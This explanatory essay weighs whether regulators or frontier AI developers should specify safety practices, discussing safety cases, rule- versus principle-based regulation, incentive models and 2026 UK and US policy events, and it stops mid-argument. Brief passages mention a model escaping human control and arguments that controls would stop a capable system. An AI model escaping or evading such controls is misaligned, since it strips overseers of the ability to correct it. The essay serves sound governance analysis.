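# Who should specify adequate AI safety practices: regulators or developers

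## What the question is and what a safety case does

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union want to regulate these systems because they might do severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon. If a government requires these systems to be safe enough, somebody has to decide which tests the company must run, which safeguards it must build in and which procedures it must follow. One of the main debates in AI governance is about who should decide this.

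A regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements, can order a developer to make its system safe, but usually knows less than the developer about how to do it. Schuett and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Principles to Rules* that AI companies have most of the relevant expertise, as well as private information about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. These companies gain from releasing a product and bear only part of any harm it causes. Schuett and colleagues expect that, without regulation, market incentives will lead companies to spend too little on safety.

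The United States ran into this problem in June 2026, as Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, described in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Trump administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI was apparently limiting its GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what safety standards a company would have to meet to get a wider release, so the government would refuse every request. This is one critic's opinion, and officials may have had unpublished criteria. Ball himself notes that the testing programme was classified. Still, giving power to the party with less information could plausibly produce a government that can stop a release but cannot say what would make it acceptable.

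### Five tasks

"Responsibility for AI safety" sounds like a single thing, but it covers at least five jobs, and a government can give them to different bodies:

1. Setting acceptable risk, the level of risk at or below which a company may build or release a system.
2. Specifying practices, which means deciding which tests, safeguards and procedures a company must use for its system to count as safe enough.
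3. Producing evidence, by running the tests and writing up what they found.
4. Reviewing, or judging whether practices that someone else has chosen are adequate.
5. Answering for failure, for instance by paying damages or taking the system off the market.

A draft US bill from Anthropic sets a threshold for harm separately from the safety practices it requires of companies. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than US$1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or an escape from human control. The bill also requires companies to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models. A legislator could accept the harm threshold and reject the testing requirements, or the reverse.

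Company leaders have proposed other divisions of responsibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing and a government that can block or reverse a release, on the model of the US aviation regulator, according to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that a standards body, with funding from developers and backing from Washington, should test models up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes the news site Axios as saying that the company chiefs now agree on regulation, "differing mainly on who holds the authority". The quotation doesn't specify whether this means the power to block a release or the separate power to write the test.

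People who trust regulators and people who trust developers disagree mostly about who should specify practices. They often confuse this with setting acceptable risk, partly because "setting safety standards" can mean either. For example, Schuett and colleagues give as one reason for regulation that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society. This is a good reason for a public body to decide how much danger the public should bear, but it does not show that officials should choose the tests. The opposite mistake is to argue that companies should decide how safe is safe enough because officials do not understand model testing.

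The two tasks merge in one common situation, when the law says only that a system must not pose "unacceptable risk". Whoever picks the tests and the pass mark then also picks the level of risk, even if nobody intended that. The tasks are therefore separate only to the extent that the law specifies the acceptable level of risk.

### One requirement in four forms

Regulators can write a safety requirement in ways that leave more or less for the developer to specify. The table shows four forms of a requirement that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. The wordings are illustrative, and the 20 per cent figure is invented.

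| Form of regulation | The requirement | What the developer decides | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | "Before release, run the listed biology and cyber-attack tests, with the listed tools and number of attempts, and file the results." | Very little | Whether the developer ran the tests |
| Performance-based | "Do not release a model that scores above 20 per cent on the named test of help with biological weapons." | How to keep the score down | The score |
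| Management-based | "Work out which dangerous capabilities the model might have, plan how to test for them, carry out the plan and keep records." | Which capabilities to look for, and how | Whether the plan is serious and the developer followed it |
| Principle-based | "Use adequate methods to test the model for dangerous capabilities before release." | What "adequate" requires | Whether the methods were adequate in this case |

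Rules can be very specific. US guidance for biological laboratories, which Schuett and colleagues use as an example, covers where to put the sinks for handwashing. They treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum, and their own sample rule for AI falls between them. It requires a developer to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release, but leaves open which capabilities to test for and how thoroughly. The second omission matters a lot because a company could fully comply with a weak test, while testers who give a model better prompts or tools, or train it further, can get much more out of it than testers who simply ask.

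Scholars use the names of the other three forms inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues report that some treat "performance-based" and "management-based" as near-synonyms of "principle-based", because all three are less specific than rules. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, instead group mandatory performance levels with prescriptive rules, since both require the regulator to know exactly what to demand. (The US National Academies call mandatory performance levels "micro-ends", prescriptive rules "micro-means", and management-based regulation "macro-means".) Coglianese and Crum's grouping is more useful for the question of who specifies. A performance standard spares the regulator from choosing safeguards, but somebody still has to find a measurement that tracks the danger. Coglianese and Crum say this is feasible for an AI-assisted car brake but harder for a general-purpose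 model with an open-ended range of uses.

Their answer is management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, defined this as requiring firms to plan towards public goals while letting them choose the means. Drawing on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they found that it can work well when firms differ a lot and regulators have trouble monitoring results. They also warned that "good management" is an ambiguous standard to enforce. A firm with an excellent planning process can still make an unsafe product.

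### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, point by point and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It fits most naturally under a principle-based or performance-based duty, where the regulator states what the developer has to achieve, and the developer chooses the means and must prove they are good enough. The method comes from industries such as petrochemicals and rail, and its supporters like it partly because it lets developers, who know the most about their systems, specify the safety practices.

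*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and fills in each part for an imaginary system.

The scope defines what the safety case covers and when it stops being valid. The system is a neural network with a trillion parameters. The developer trained it on web text, using 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, then adjusted it with human feedback. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer allows a margin for later improvement, including a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. Once the system improves beyond that margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

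The objective defines what level of risk is acceptable. In the sketch, the developer must show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, and they do not claim that a safety case structured this way would be sound even for near-term systems. They add that regulators typically set the objectives where a safety case is part of regulation, but that developers sometimes choose them, and the reviewer should then assess that choice too.

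A developer could not confirm a figure like that by observation alone, because 95 per cent confidence would require roughly 30 million years of operation without such an event. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on its argument. In the sketch, the developer makes an "inability argument", which is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer names a set of capability red lines, the levels of ability at which it considers serious danger to begin, and claims that the system is below all of them.

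The evidence must then support each claim. It includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, the views of named experts on where the red lines belong, and the test results and the script that produced them. It also includes a report from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, and a forecast of how much later enhancements might increase the system's capabilities.

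A reviewer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, then checks whether the claims, if true, would show that the objective is met, and whether the evidence supports those claims. The sketch looks weak on the first check. Experts might well agree that a system below the red lines is harmless, but nothing in the list of evidence turns their agreement into a probability of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use looser, qualitative objectives, which avoids this gap but leaves the risk level vague.

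Inability arguments also stop working once a system is capable enough to do serious harm. The developer must then argue something harder, such as that outside controls would stop the system or that it reliably will not misuse its capabilities. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods existed for supporting such arguments. Developers may already need them in cybersecurity, since Amodei was citing "very real risks" from frontier models by June 2026, in the essay that Turan reports.

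Nobody has yet produced a complete safety case for a frontier AI system. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body without regulatory powers, say in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they cannot yet write full and correct ones. The open problems they list include how to word the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from a UK doctoral training centre, notes that safety cases have a growing place in developers' policies and international research agendas, but the AI examples it builds on are still theoretical "sketches".

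### Safety cases, safety frameworks and checklists

Developers already publish similar-looking documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks, whereas a safety case concerns a single system in a single context of use. In a framework, the company typically names the capabilities that worry it, sets thresholds, and says what it will do when a model reaches one.

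A developer can use its own framework in a safety case by arguing that a new model falls below every threshold in the framework. That argument alone shows only that the developer followed its own rules. Buhl and colleagues say the developer must also justify the framework, by explaining why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way.

A checklist is not enough to show that a model is safe. A developer can truthfully say "We tested the model with state-of-the-art techniques" about a dangerous model, because the statement only describes a procedure. An inspector with a checklist checks whether the developer completed each item. A safety case requires the developer to explain why those steps were sufficient, and a reviewer can disagree with the explanation.

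### From author to reviewer to decision-maker

In Buhl and colleagues' account, the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the reviewed case goes to whoever decides on the release. In the UK institute's version, a red team or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments. Ideally, the developer starts writing before training, to find gaps while there is still time to change the design, and continues after release, when a new way around the safeguards may make an earlier claim false. In nuclear energy, the regulator commonly comments on early drafts.

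The reviewer and the decision-maker can be inside or outside the company. If the reviewer is an internal team and the decision-maker is the company's board, the developer writes the safety case, reviews it and decides what to do about it. The institute's researchers think safety cases are probably most useful inside companies for now. In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. The developer still chooses the practices, but it has to convince a regulator that does not profit from the decision.

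## The case for developers specifying and justifying their own practices

The argument for letting developers choose their own safety tests and safeguards is that, at present, nobody else can choose them well. The argument does not require trusting developers, and its main academic supporters, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and their co-authors, expect companies to spend too little on safety if nobody checks.

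The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows in detail which practices make a frontier AI system safe enough, and the answer changes as the systems change.
2. A regulator that writes detailed rules now will get some of them wrong and will be slow to correct them.
3. Developers know more about their systems than the regulator does, and can find out more at lower cost.
4. Developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do, so they will do too little if left alone.
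5. A regulator can judge whether practices are adequate even when it could not have devised them.

On this view, the law should state the goal, let the developer choose the means, and require the developer to justify that choice to a regulator that can reject it.

### The trouble with writing rules now

One of the sample rules in *From Principles to Rules* would require developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI developed it, and for several years developers relied on it to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might be more effective. If a government had required the older technique by law, developers would have had to keep using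 it until the law changed, even if a better one was available.

Rules also give companies little reason to look for anything better, since they get no legal credit for safeguards the rules don't cover. Coglianese and Lazer similarly argued that a company required to install a particular pollution filter may come to rely on it and never consider using less of the toxic chemical it captures.

The premises are a little in tension. If nobody knows which practices work, then developers don't know either, and their superior knowledge may only be a better-informed guess. Supporters can reply that developers are in a better position to find out. They can also point out that a rule lets a developer release its system after carrying out the listed steps, even if those steps turn out to be useless, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough. If nobody can show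 that, the system stays unreleased, a consequence Buhl and colleagues accept for sufficiently advanced systems. Preventing release when safety can't be shown seems to me the best reason in the literature for preferring safety cases, and it would hold even if developers knew very little.

### How rules and safety cases compare

Buhl and colleagues compare specific rules with safety cases on nine points. They judge safety cases better on flexibility, innovation and the allocation of responsibility.

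Their entry on the allocation of responsibility most clearly states the argument that developers should specify safety practices because they know more. Under specific rules, regulators have to identify adequate safety practices, which may be hard because they have less information, fewer resources and less AI expertise. Under safety cases, developers have to specify the practices, which the entry describes as "efficient given that they tend to have more information, resources, and AI expertise".

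"Efficient" here means only that the developer can find a good practice with fewer resources than the regulator can. The developer may still not adopt it. "Responsibility" covers the job of finding the practice, but not the duty to pay if it fails. Schuett and colleagues warn that broad principles can leave gaps in accountability because they shift part of the responsibility for meeting the regulatory goal from policymakers to companies.

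The table summarises the other six points. Buhl and colleagues think the top three count against safety cases and the bottom three could count for or against them.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Usually public, clear and short enough for outsiders to check | May be partly secret, long and technical |
| Consistency | The regulator applies the same objective test to everyone | A lot depends on the regulator's judgement |
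| Cost to the developer | Often cheaper to comply with, and more certain, unless the rules demand pointless work | Higher compliance costs and more legal uncertainty |
| Gaming | Developers can exploit loopholes and gaps | A weak case may pass, because review is subjective |
| Regulatory capture | Lobbyists may find rule-making an easier target | Reviewers have more room for favours, and may depend more on industry for information |
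| Cost to the regulator | Expensive to write and update, cheap to check | Possibly cheaper to set up, expensive to review |

Buhl and colleagues raise a serious objection in their discussion of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation towards the interests of the firms it governs. They say that regulators who do not have to specify practices may develop less expertise of their own. That lack of expertise would then be a reason to keep leaving the job to developers. But they also expect regulators to learn from the safety cases they receive and to use that knowledge to write rules for less advanced systems. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the regulator employs people who can follow the arguments in those safety cases.

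### The conditions under which safety cases are preferable

Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is better in the abstract. They list six conditions that favour safety cases, and consider how far each one holds for frontier AI:

- Experts have little confidence about which precise actions reduce risk. This is likely to hold, because frontier systems are new, fast-changing and general-purpose, lack standard designs, and work in ways that nobody understands mechanistically.
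- Rules are slow and difficult to change, so outdated ones lock in poor practices. The speed of AI development is one of their main reasons for wanting a flexible approach.
- Developers have much better information and expertise than regulators. This is likely to hold even though several governments have set up AI safety institutes. Developers get information earlier, and may struggle to pass on some of what they know even when the law requires them to share it.
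- The activity is very risky, which makes it worth imposing higher costs on developers. They call this only "possible", because experts disagree about the risks, though they find it hard to rule out that future systems will be dangerous.
- The requirement covers few developers, so that the regulator can review each case promptly and thoroughly. This is likely to hold while frontier AI takes so much money, computing power and specialist skill to build.
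- The developers can absorb the costs. Only fairly rich companies can build frontier systems, and Buhl and colleagues think the costs "seem bearable".

They conclude that these conditions favour safety cases for deciding when a release would pose unacceptable risk.

Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases because of expertise, the pace of change and the cost of review. They explain in a footnote that two other considerations, the regulator's capacity and the conflict between developers' interests and the public's, don't clearly favour either approach. Officials need capacity either to write rules or to enforce principles, so a government with too few experts can't solve that problem by delegating to developers. Conflicting interests remain a problem under both approaches, because rules have loopholes and safety cases depend on subjective judgement, and it is unclear which are easier to game.

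### Seven assumptions

*From Principles to Rules* reaches a similar conclusion about principle-based regulation in general. This is not independent support, since Schuett, Markus Anderljung and Leonie Koessler are authors of both papers. But Schuett and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their recommendation depends on:

- (A) The risks of frontier AI are changing rapidly, and people understand them poorly.
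- (B) Many safety practices are still immature.
- (C) Developers are best placed to come up with better ones.
- (D) Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- (E) Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- (F) Regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to set detailed rules.
- (G) Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

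They say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if any of these is open to dispute, and some of them are.

Schuett and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to innovate because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other institutions, and can give their researchers unrestricted access to models. However, access is partly the companies' own choice, and a law that gave outside researchers the same access would remove some of the advantage. Schuett and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they say the case for rules would be stronger if others, such as academics, could innovate on safety about as well as developers. It would also be stronger, they say, if adequate safety measures already existed and policymakers knew how to write them down, or if legal certainty were a key goal. In 2024, they did not think any of these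 conditions held.

The assumption about incentives supports close oversight, but not any particular form of regulation. A company that wants to cut corners can interpret a broad duty in its own favor, or follow a detailed rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of a firm gaming the rules.

The case depends mostly on the assumption that regulators can assess practices better than they can prescribe them. Schuett and colleagues say that regulators have, or will soon have, some of the necessary expertise and can ask independent experts for the rest. They also say that assessing practices is "significantly easier" than specifying them, but they don't demonstrate this. If this is false, a developer's justification is worth little, however much the developer knows.

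### Deciding one requirement at a time

Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding how specific each requirement should be and who should fill in the details. They do not propose leaving everything to developers.

How detailed a rule can be depends on how well people understand the risks, whether it is clear which specific behaviour would reduce them, how important legal certainty is, and how closely companies' incentives match the regulation's goal. A detailed rule can work if people understand the risk and the remedy, but the requirement should stay broad if they understand neither.

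Four more questions help to decide who should write whatever detail there is:

- How much expertise and information does each body have?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that?
- How well do the body's own incentives match the goal?
- Can a higher body oversee a lower one, and take the job back if necessary?

The candidates for specifying safety practices are legislators, regulators and standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization. Developers are not among them, and decide what the other three leave open because it is left to them, not because they are the best qualified.

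Schuett and colleagues apply the method to nine practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They call the method "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure where many of the practices belong, but two of the results show how it works.

One possible requirement is a responsible capability scaling policy, the UK paper's term for a safety framework in which the developer also commits to pausing if it cannot add the safeguards it has promised. Schuett and colleagues think the requirement should stay abstract for now because the risks are changing, the methods for setting thresholds are new, there are no best practices for the tests, and experts disagree about which safeguards would be enough. Legislators, regulators and standard-setting bodies lack the expertise to fill in the details and might not be able to update them quickly enough. Regulators should therefore start by overseeing the policies that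 companies write for themselves. Even so, legislation could be at least as specific as the voluntary commitments 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

The other is a requirement to report information about models to the government or the public, for which they want quite specific rules. It is fairly clear what governments should ask for, and many companies already publish model cards, which are short standardised descriptions of a model. Companies also have a reason to withhold information, because they want to protect their intellectual property. Regulators collect information all the time and can write these requirements themselves, since an official can ask for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities without knowing how to run them.

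Schuett and colleagues count a company's wish to keep secrets as a reason for detailed reporting rules. They do not count its wish to release its product as a reason for detailed rules on scaling policies, although that wish is presumably at least as strong and a scaling policy might block the release. They would probably answer that a detailed rule is no use when nobody knows what to put in it. This fits their method, in which considerable oversight is an alternative to a detailed rule when a company's interests diverge from the public's.

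Developers' advantage in knowledge also varies by practice. For security controls that stop people stealing a model, Schuett and colleagues want a medium level of detail, because national security experts have information about sophisticated attackers, some of it classified, that many people in the industry lack. The premise that developers know best is therefore too broad, and a government would have to check it for each practice.

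### An older theory of delegation

Economists and legal scholars studied this problem long before it arose for frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results. A government can intervene at any stage, by requiring a plan, prescribing the action or setting a standard for the result. All three would work equally well if regulation cost nothing to design and enforce. In practice, the best choice depends on which information is expensive for the government to obtain.

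The best way to regulate an industry depends partly on how costly it is to measure results and how similar the firms are, both to one another and over time. If a government can cheaply measure a factory's emissions, it can set a limit and let the factory decide how to meet it. If firms all use much the same stable technology, the government can study it once and prescribe a good method for everyone.

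Management-based regulation suits the remaining cases, where results are hard to measure and firms differ or keep changing. In food safety, for instance, inspectors cannot see or smell microbes on meat, and processors must sometimes ship the meat before lab results arrive.

Frontier AI seems to fit this theory. Regulators worry most about rare disasters, which nobody can measure in advance. The few frontier developers may well use similar methods at any given moment, but those methods change quickly. Under the theory, that is enough to make prescribing a technology a poor choice.

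Coglianese and Lazer also assume that firms can generally work out how to achieve a public goal more easily than the government. They add that this does not settle which kind of regulation to choose, because firms have no motive to spend money on public goals or to reveal what they know. So they ask what a firm would do if nobody forced it.

Suppose that planning costs a firm C, and that carrying out the plan brings it a payoff of M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only after it has done the planning, so it has to decide whether to plan on the basis of the expected payoff, E(M). Without any legal pressure, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and then carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. This gives four cases:

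| Would the firm plan unprompted? | Would it carry out the plan unprompted? | What the government has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Massachusetts based a law on the second row. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. Firms do not have to follow their plans, but the hope is that they will find savings worth making anyway.

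If a government only requires firms to carry out the plans they make, as in the third row, firms have a reason not to plan, or to hide what they find. An AI developer that had to adopt every safeguard its research recommended would have a reason to do less of that research. The government would also need to require the research and make sure it could see the findings.

Coglianese and Lazer think the arrangement in the last row is probably the most common, and it is also the most demanding for the regulator, which has to evaluate both the planning and the follow-through. If the regulator cannot evaluate the planning, they expect firms to produce plans that minimise their own costs. Penalties can change a firm's behaviour only if the regulator has a realistic chance of detecting a breach, or can make them severe enough to offset a low chance of detection.

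### What knowledge is worth without an incentive

An invented example shows how much depends on incentives. Suppose an AI system will cause an expected harm of 100 if nobody acts. Two safety practices are available, and each costs 10. Practice A averts 80 of the harm and practice B averts 40. After subtracting the cost, A is worth 70 to society and B is worth 30.

The regulator cannot tell A from B, so it mandates one at random. Society gains 70 half the time and 30 the other half, for an average of 50. The developer can tell them apart, and if it adopts A, society gains 70, so the developer's superior knowledge is worth 20.

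However, the developer pays the full 10 for practice A and bears only part of the harm. If its share of the harm is *s*, A saves it 80*s*. It will adopt A unprompted only if 80*s* is greater than 10, so it must bear more than one eighth of the harm. A developer that bears one twentieth would spend 10 to save 4, so it does nothing, and society gains nothing, which is much worse than the expected result of the regulator's coin toss.

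Leaving the choice to the developer without further checks therefore gains 20 compared with the random rule if the developer bears enough of the harm, and loses 50 if it does not. A regulator that is unsure whether the developer bears enough should delegate only if it puts the probability above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

A penalty can fix this version of the problem. The developer that bears one twentieth of the harm would be 6 worse off if it adopted practice A. If the regulator would catch it doing nothing half the time, any fine above 12 makes adopting A better for the developer than doing nothing. A and B cost the same, but A reduces the developer's own losses, so the developer will choose A without the regulator having to learn which practice is better.

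The problem is harder if the worse practice is cheaper. If B costs 4 instead of 10, it is worth 36 to society, and the random rule yields 53 on average. The same developer, under a legal duty to adopt some safety practice, would now have a net loss of 6 from A but only 2 from B, so it adopts B. Society gains 36, less than under the random rule, even though the developer knew that A was better. To prevent this, the regulator has to recognise that B is inadequate when the developer presents it as adequate.

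The numbers are arbitrary, and a real regulator rarely knows so little that it must choose at random, but the same reasoning applies generally. A developer's greater knowledge makes delegation efficient only if the developer has a reason to use that knowledge, either because it bears enough of the harm or because a competent reviewer would reject the weaker practice.

### Oversight, capacity and a growing body of rules

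Supporters of letting developers specify their own practices also want regulators to have considerable power. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers interpret their duties. Regulators would need investigative powers, and developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new frontier system. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators should be able to correct a company's practices when they fall short. Independent bodies should test models for dangerous capabilities and check whether companies have followed their own policies.

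They also want governments to build up regulatory capacity "urgently", until officials can assess a safety case or a scaling policy without outside help. Buhl and colleagues say the reviewing body should ideally have expertise in both AI and risk assessment, time to study cases in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the models. To recruit such experts, governments may have to pay more than usual. Buhl and colleagues advise decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until the reviewers are good enough, and say that using them may be inadvisable if nobody addresses the problems of method and review.

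One of their interim suggestions is to require developers to submit safety cases to a regulator that has no power to punish them or block a release. Officials would gain experience, and the government could add enforcement powers if evidence emerged that future models posed a serious risk. This is a sensible way to train reviewers, but the developer in the example, which bears one twentieth of the harm, would still have no financial reason to choose the better practice.

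Both papers predict that developers will have less discretion over time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could immediately write rules for better-understood risks, or mandate particular safeguards. As AI advances, regulators could also use safety cases to identify best practices and turn them into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Developers would then keep their discretion mainly for the newest systems, for which nobody has yet worked out suitable rules.

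US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards broader principles from the 1990s. Regulators made this change because the rules were overly burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out with more of the relevant expertise than the companies they regulated, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first.

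## The case for public authorities setting the standards

People who want public authorities to set AI safety standards can accept that developers know more about AI than officials do, but they argue that setting a standard also means choosing how much danger the public will bear, which is not just a technical question. They add that companies in a race are badly placed to decide how strict to be with themselves, and that enforcing a common rule is easier than assessing a separate safety argument from each developer. These reasons support different amounts of government control, and only the one about enforcement supports having officials write detailed requirements.

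### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose a developer and a government agree on everything that testing can reveal about a new model, including how much it will help doctors, programmers and students, and that it has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. They can still disagree about whether the company should release it, because that depends on how to weigh a small chance of many deaths against many small benefits, and on whether it is fair to endanger people who never use the product and earn nothing from it. Knowing more about machine learning doesn't help answer those questions. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but the people who live below it have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

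The people an AI system affects can't each negotiate with its developer, so someone has to decide for them, preferably someone they can vote out. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, took this position before a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

In its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth* (HC 689), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed dividing the work of setting and enforcing AI safety requirements among public authorities. According to a summary by SCL, a British technology-law society, the committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The first of the ten critical weaknesses it lists in UK safeguards is the lack of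 any definition of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the requirements.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, Alex Sobel, chair of another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls instead for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. If the reason for public control is democratic accountability, ministers have the better claim to set the standards, because voters cannot remove the head of an agency. An agency might be steadier, since a minister who sets a limit can also relax it when a large employer complains.

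Elected governments may accept more risk than a cautious company would. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes President Trump as "all-in" on speeding up AI development, and says he called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Under the democratic argument, he has a right to make that choice for Americans, even if it is a bad one. He has no right to make it for anyone else, yet a severe accident could kill people in countries that have no say in American or British policy. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on common safeguards in November 2027, which would help a little. But the lack of a world electorate doesn't strengthen the developers' claim to set the standards, since nobody elected them either.

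A limit on risk means little until someone decides how sure a developer must be of meeting it, so in practice this argument extends slightly beyond the limit itself. Suppose the law bans the release of any model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and that one new model in ten has this ability. A cheap test misses a fifth of the dangerous models, and an expensive test misses a twentieth. If developers use the cheap test, 2 per cent of new models will be dangerous and still pass. With the expensive test, the figure is 0.5 per cent. Under the same law, the public bears four times the risk if developers use the cheap test. A government that wants to control the level of risk therefore has to set the acceptable error rate too, even if someone else designs the test.

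### What competition does to a company's own standards

The previous argument would apply even to a single developer with no rivals. Competition adds a practical reason not to let companies choose how strict their safety practices should be.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two developers are each deciding whether to test a model for another two months. A company that releases early while its rival is still testing takes customers worth 5 from the rival. Every early release also costs each company 3, because an accident would bring lawsuits and damage trust in the whole industry. The table shows what one company gains or loses.

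| | The rival tests | The rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 0 | −8 |
| The company releases early | +2 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by releasing early. The rival reasons the same way, so both release early and end up at −6, when both could have had 0 by testing. A law requiring both to test would leave both better off, so an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while running a company that cuts its testing short. The problem disappears if a hasty release harms the company responsible by more than the 5 it gains in customers. Whether the problem arises therefore depends on how much a company gains from speed and how much of the damage falls on other people.

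A published minimum gives competing companies less to argue about than case-by-case review does. A competent reviewer of safety cases could also hold them to one level of strictness, but each company would propose its own level and would have a reason to cite the weakest case the reviewer had accepted from a competitor.

Companies deny that competition has this effect on them. In September 2026, the Commons committee summoned four of them to a hearing on 13 October, partly to find out which international requirements would prevent a "race to the bottom", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon points out that his company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough". This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give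 up a release. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model failed it, and outsiders can learn little from one cancelled release about the models that passed. The committee also heard from former employees, who described commercial pressures and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Those who leave a company and testify about it are probably not typical of its staff, so their testimony doesn't settle the matter either.

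The bigger problem for this argument is that governments compete too. A rule helps only if it binds all the competitors, and Trump opposes restrictions because of competition from China. A single US state looks like an especially weak place to start. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours and supports California's plans, disagrees. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he argues that the leading companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that its laws can, with some limits, reach companies that do business there. That may be enough to stop American developers from undercutting each other, but it would not bind a Chinese developer with no business in California.

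### When it pays to settle the details in advance

Companies themselves see advantages in uniform rules. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommending that the state avoid requirements that duplicate or are inconsistent with those of similar democratic governments. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that executives from Microsoft and Meta told a parliamentary inquiry they would welcome more harmonised standards. Meta's representative added that the company doesn't build separate models for different countries. These companies want one set of rules instead of many, but those rules could still be lenient.

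Uniform rules also save regulators money. Several UK regulators told the same inquiry that their greatest difficulty was a lack of resources, more than a lack of legal powers. One official can check whether a company reported an accident on time, but it takes a team of specialists to check whether a safety case supports its conclusion.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow examined when this kind of saving is worth having. He classified laws by when someone decides what they require. With a rule, lawmakers decide before people act, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With what Kaplow called a standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. People who call for AI safety "standards" often want something closer to his rules, so "broad duty" is a clearer name for what he called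 a standard.

A rule takes more work to write than a broad duty, because someone has to study the problem and reach a decision in advance, but a broad duty takes more work to apply. The people it covers have to guess what a court would think, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court then has to study the problem itself. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. Kaplow concluded that the choice depends mainly on how often the law will apply. Deciding in advance is more efficient if thousands of people will face the same situation, while waiting for a case is more efficient if the situation is rare and differs each time.

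A rule is cheaper overall if *n* × *S* is greater than *W*, where *W* is the extra cost of writing the rule, *S* is the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* is the number of times anyone does.

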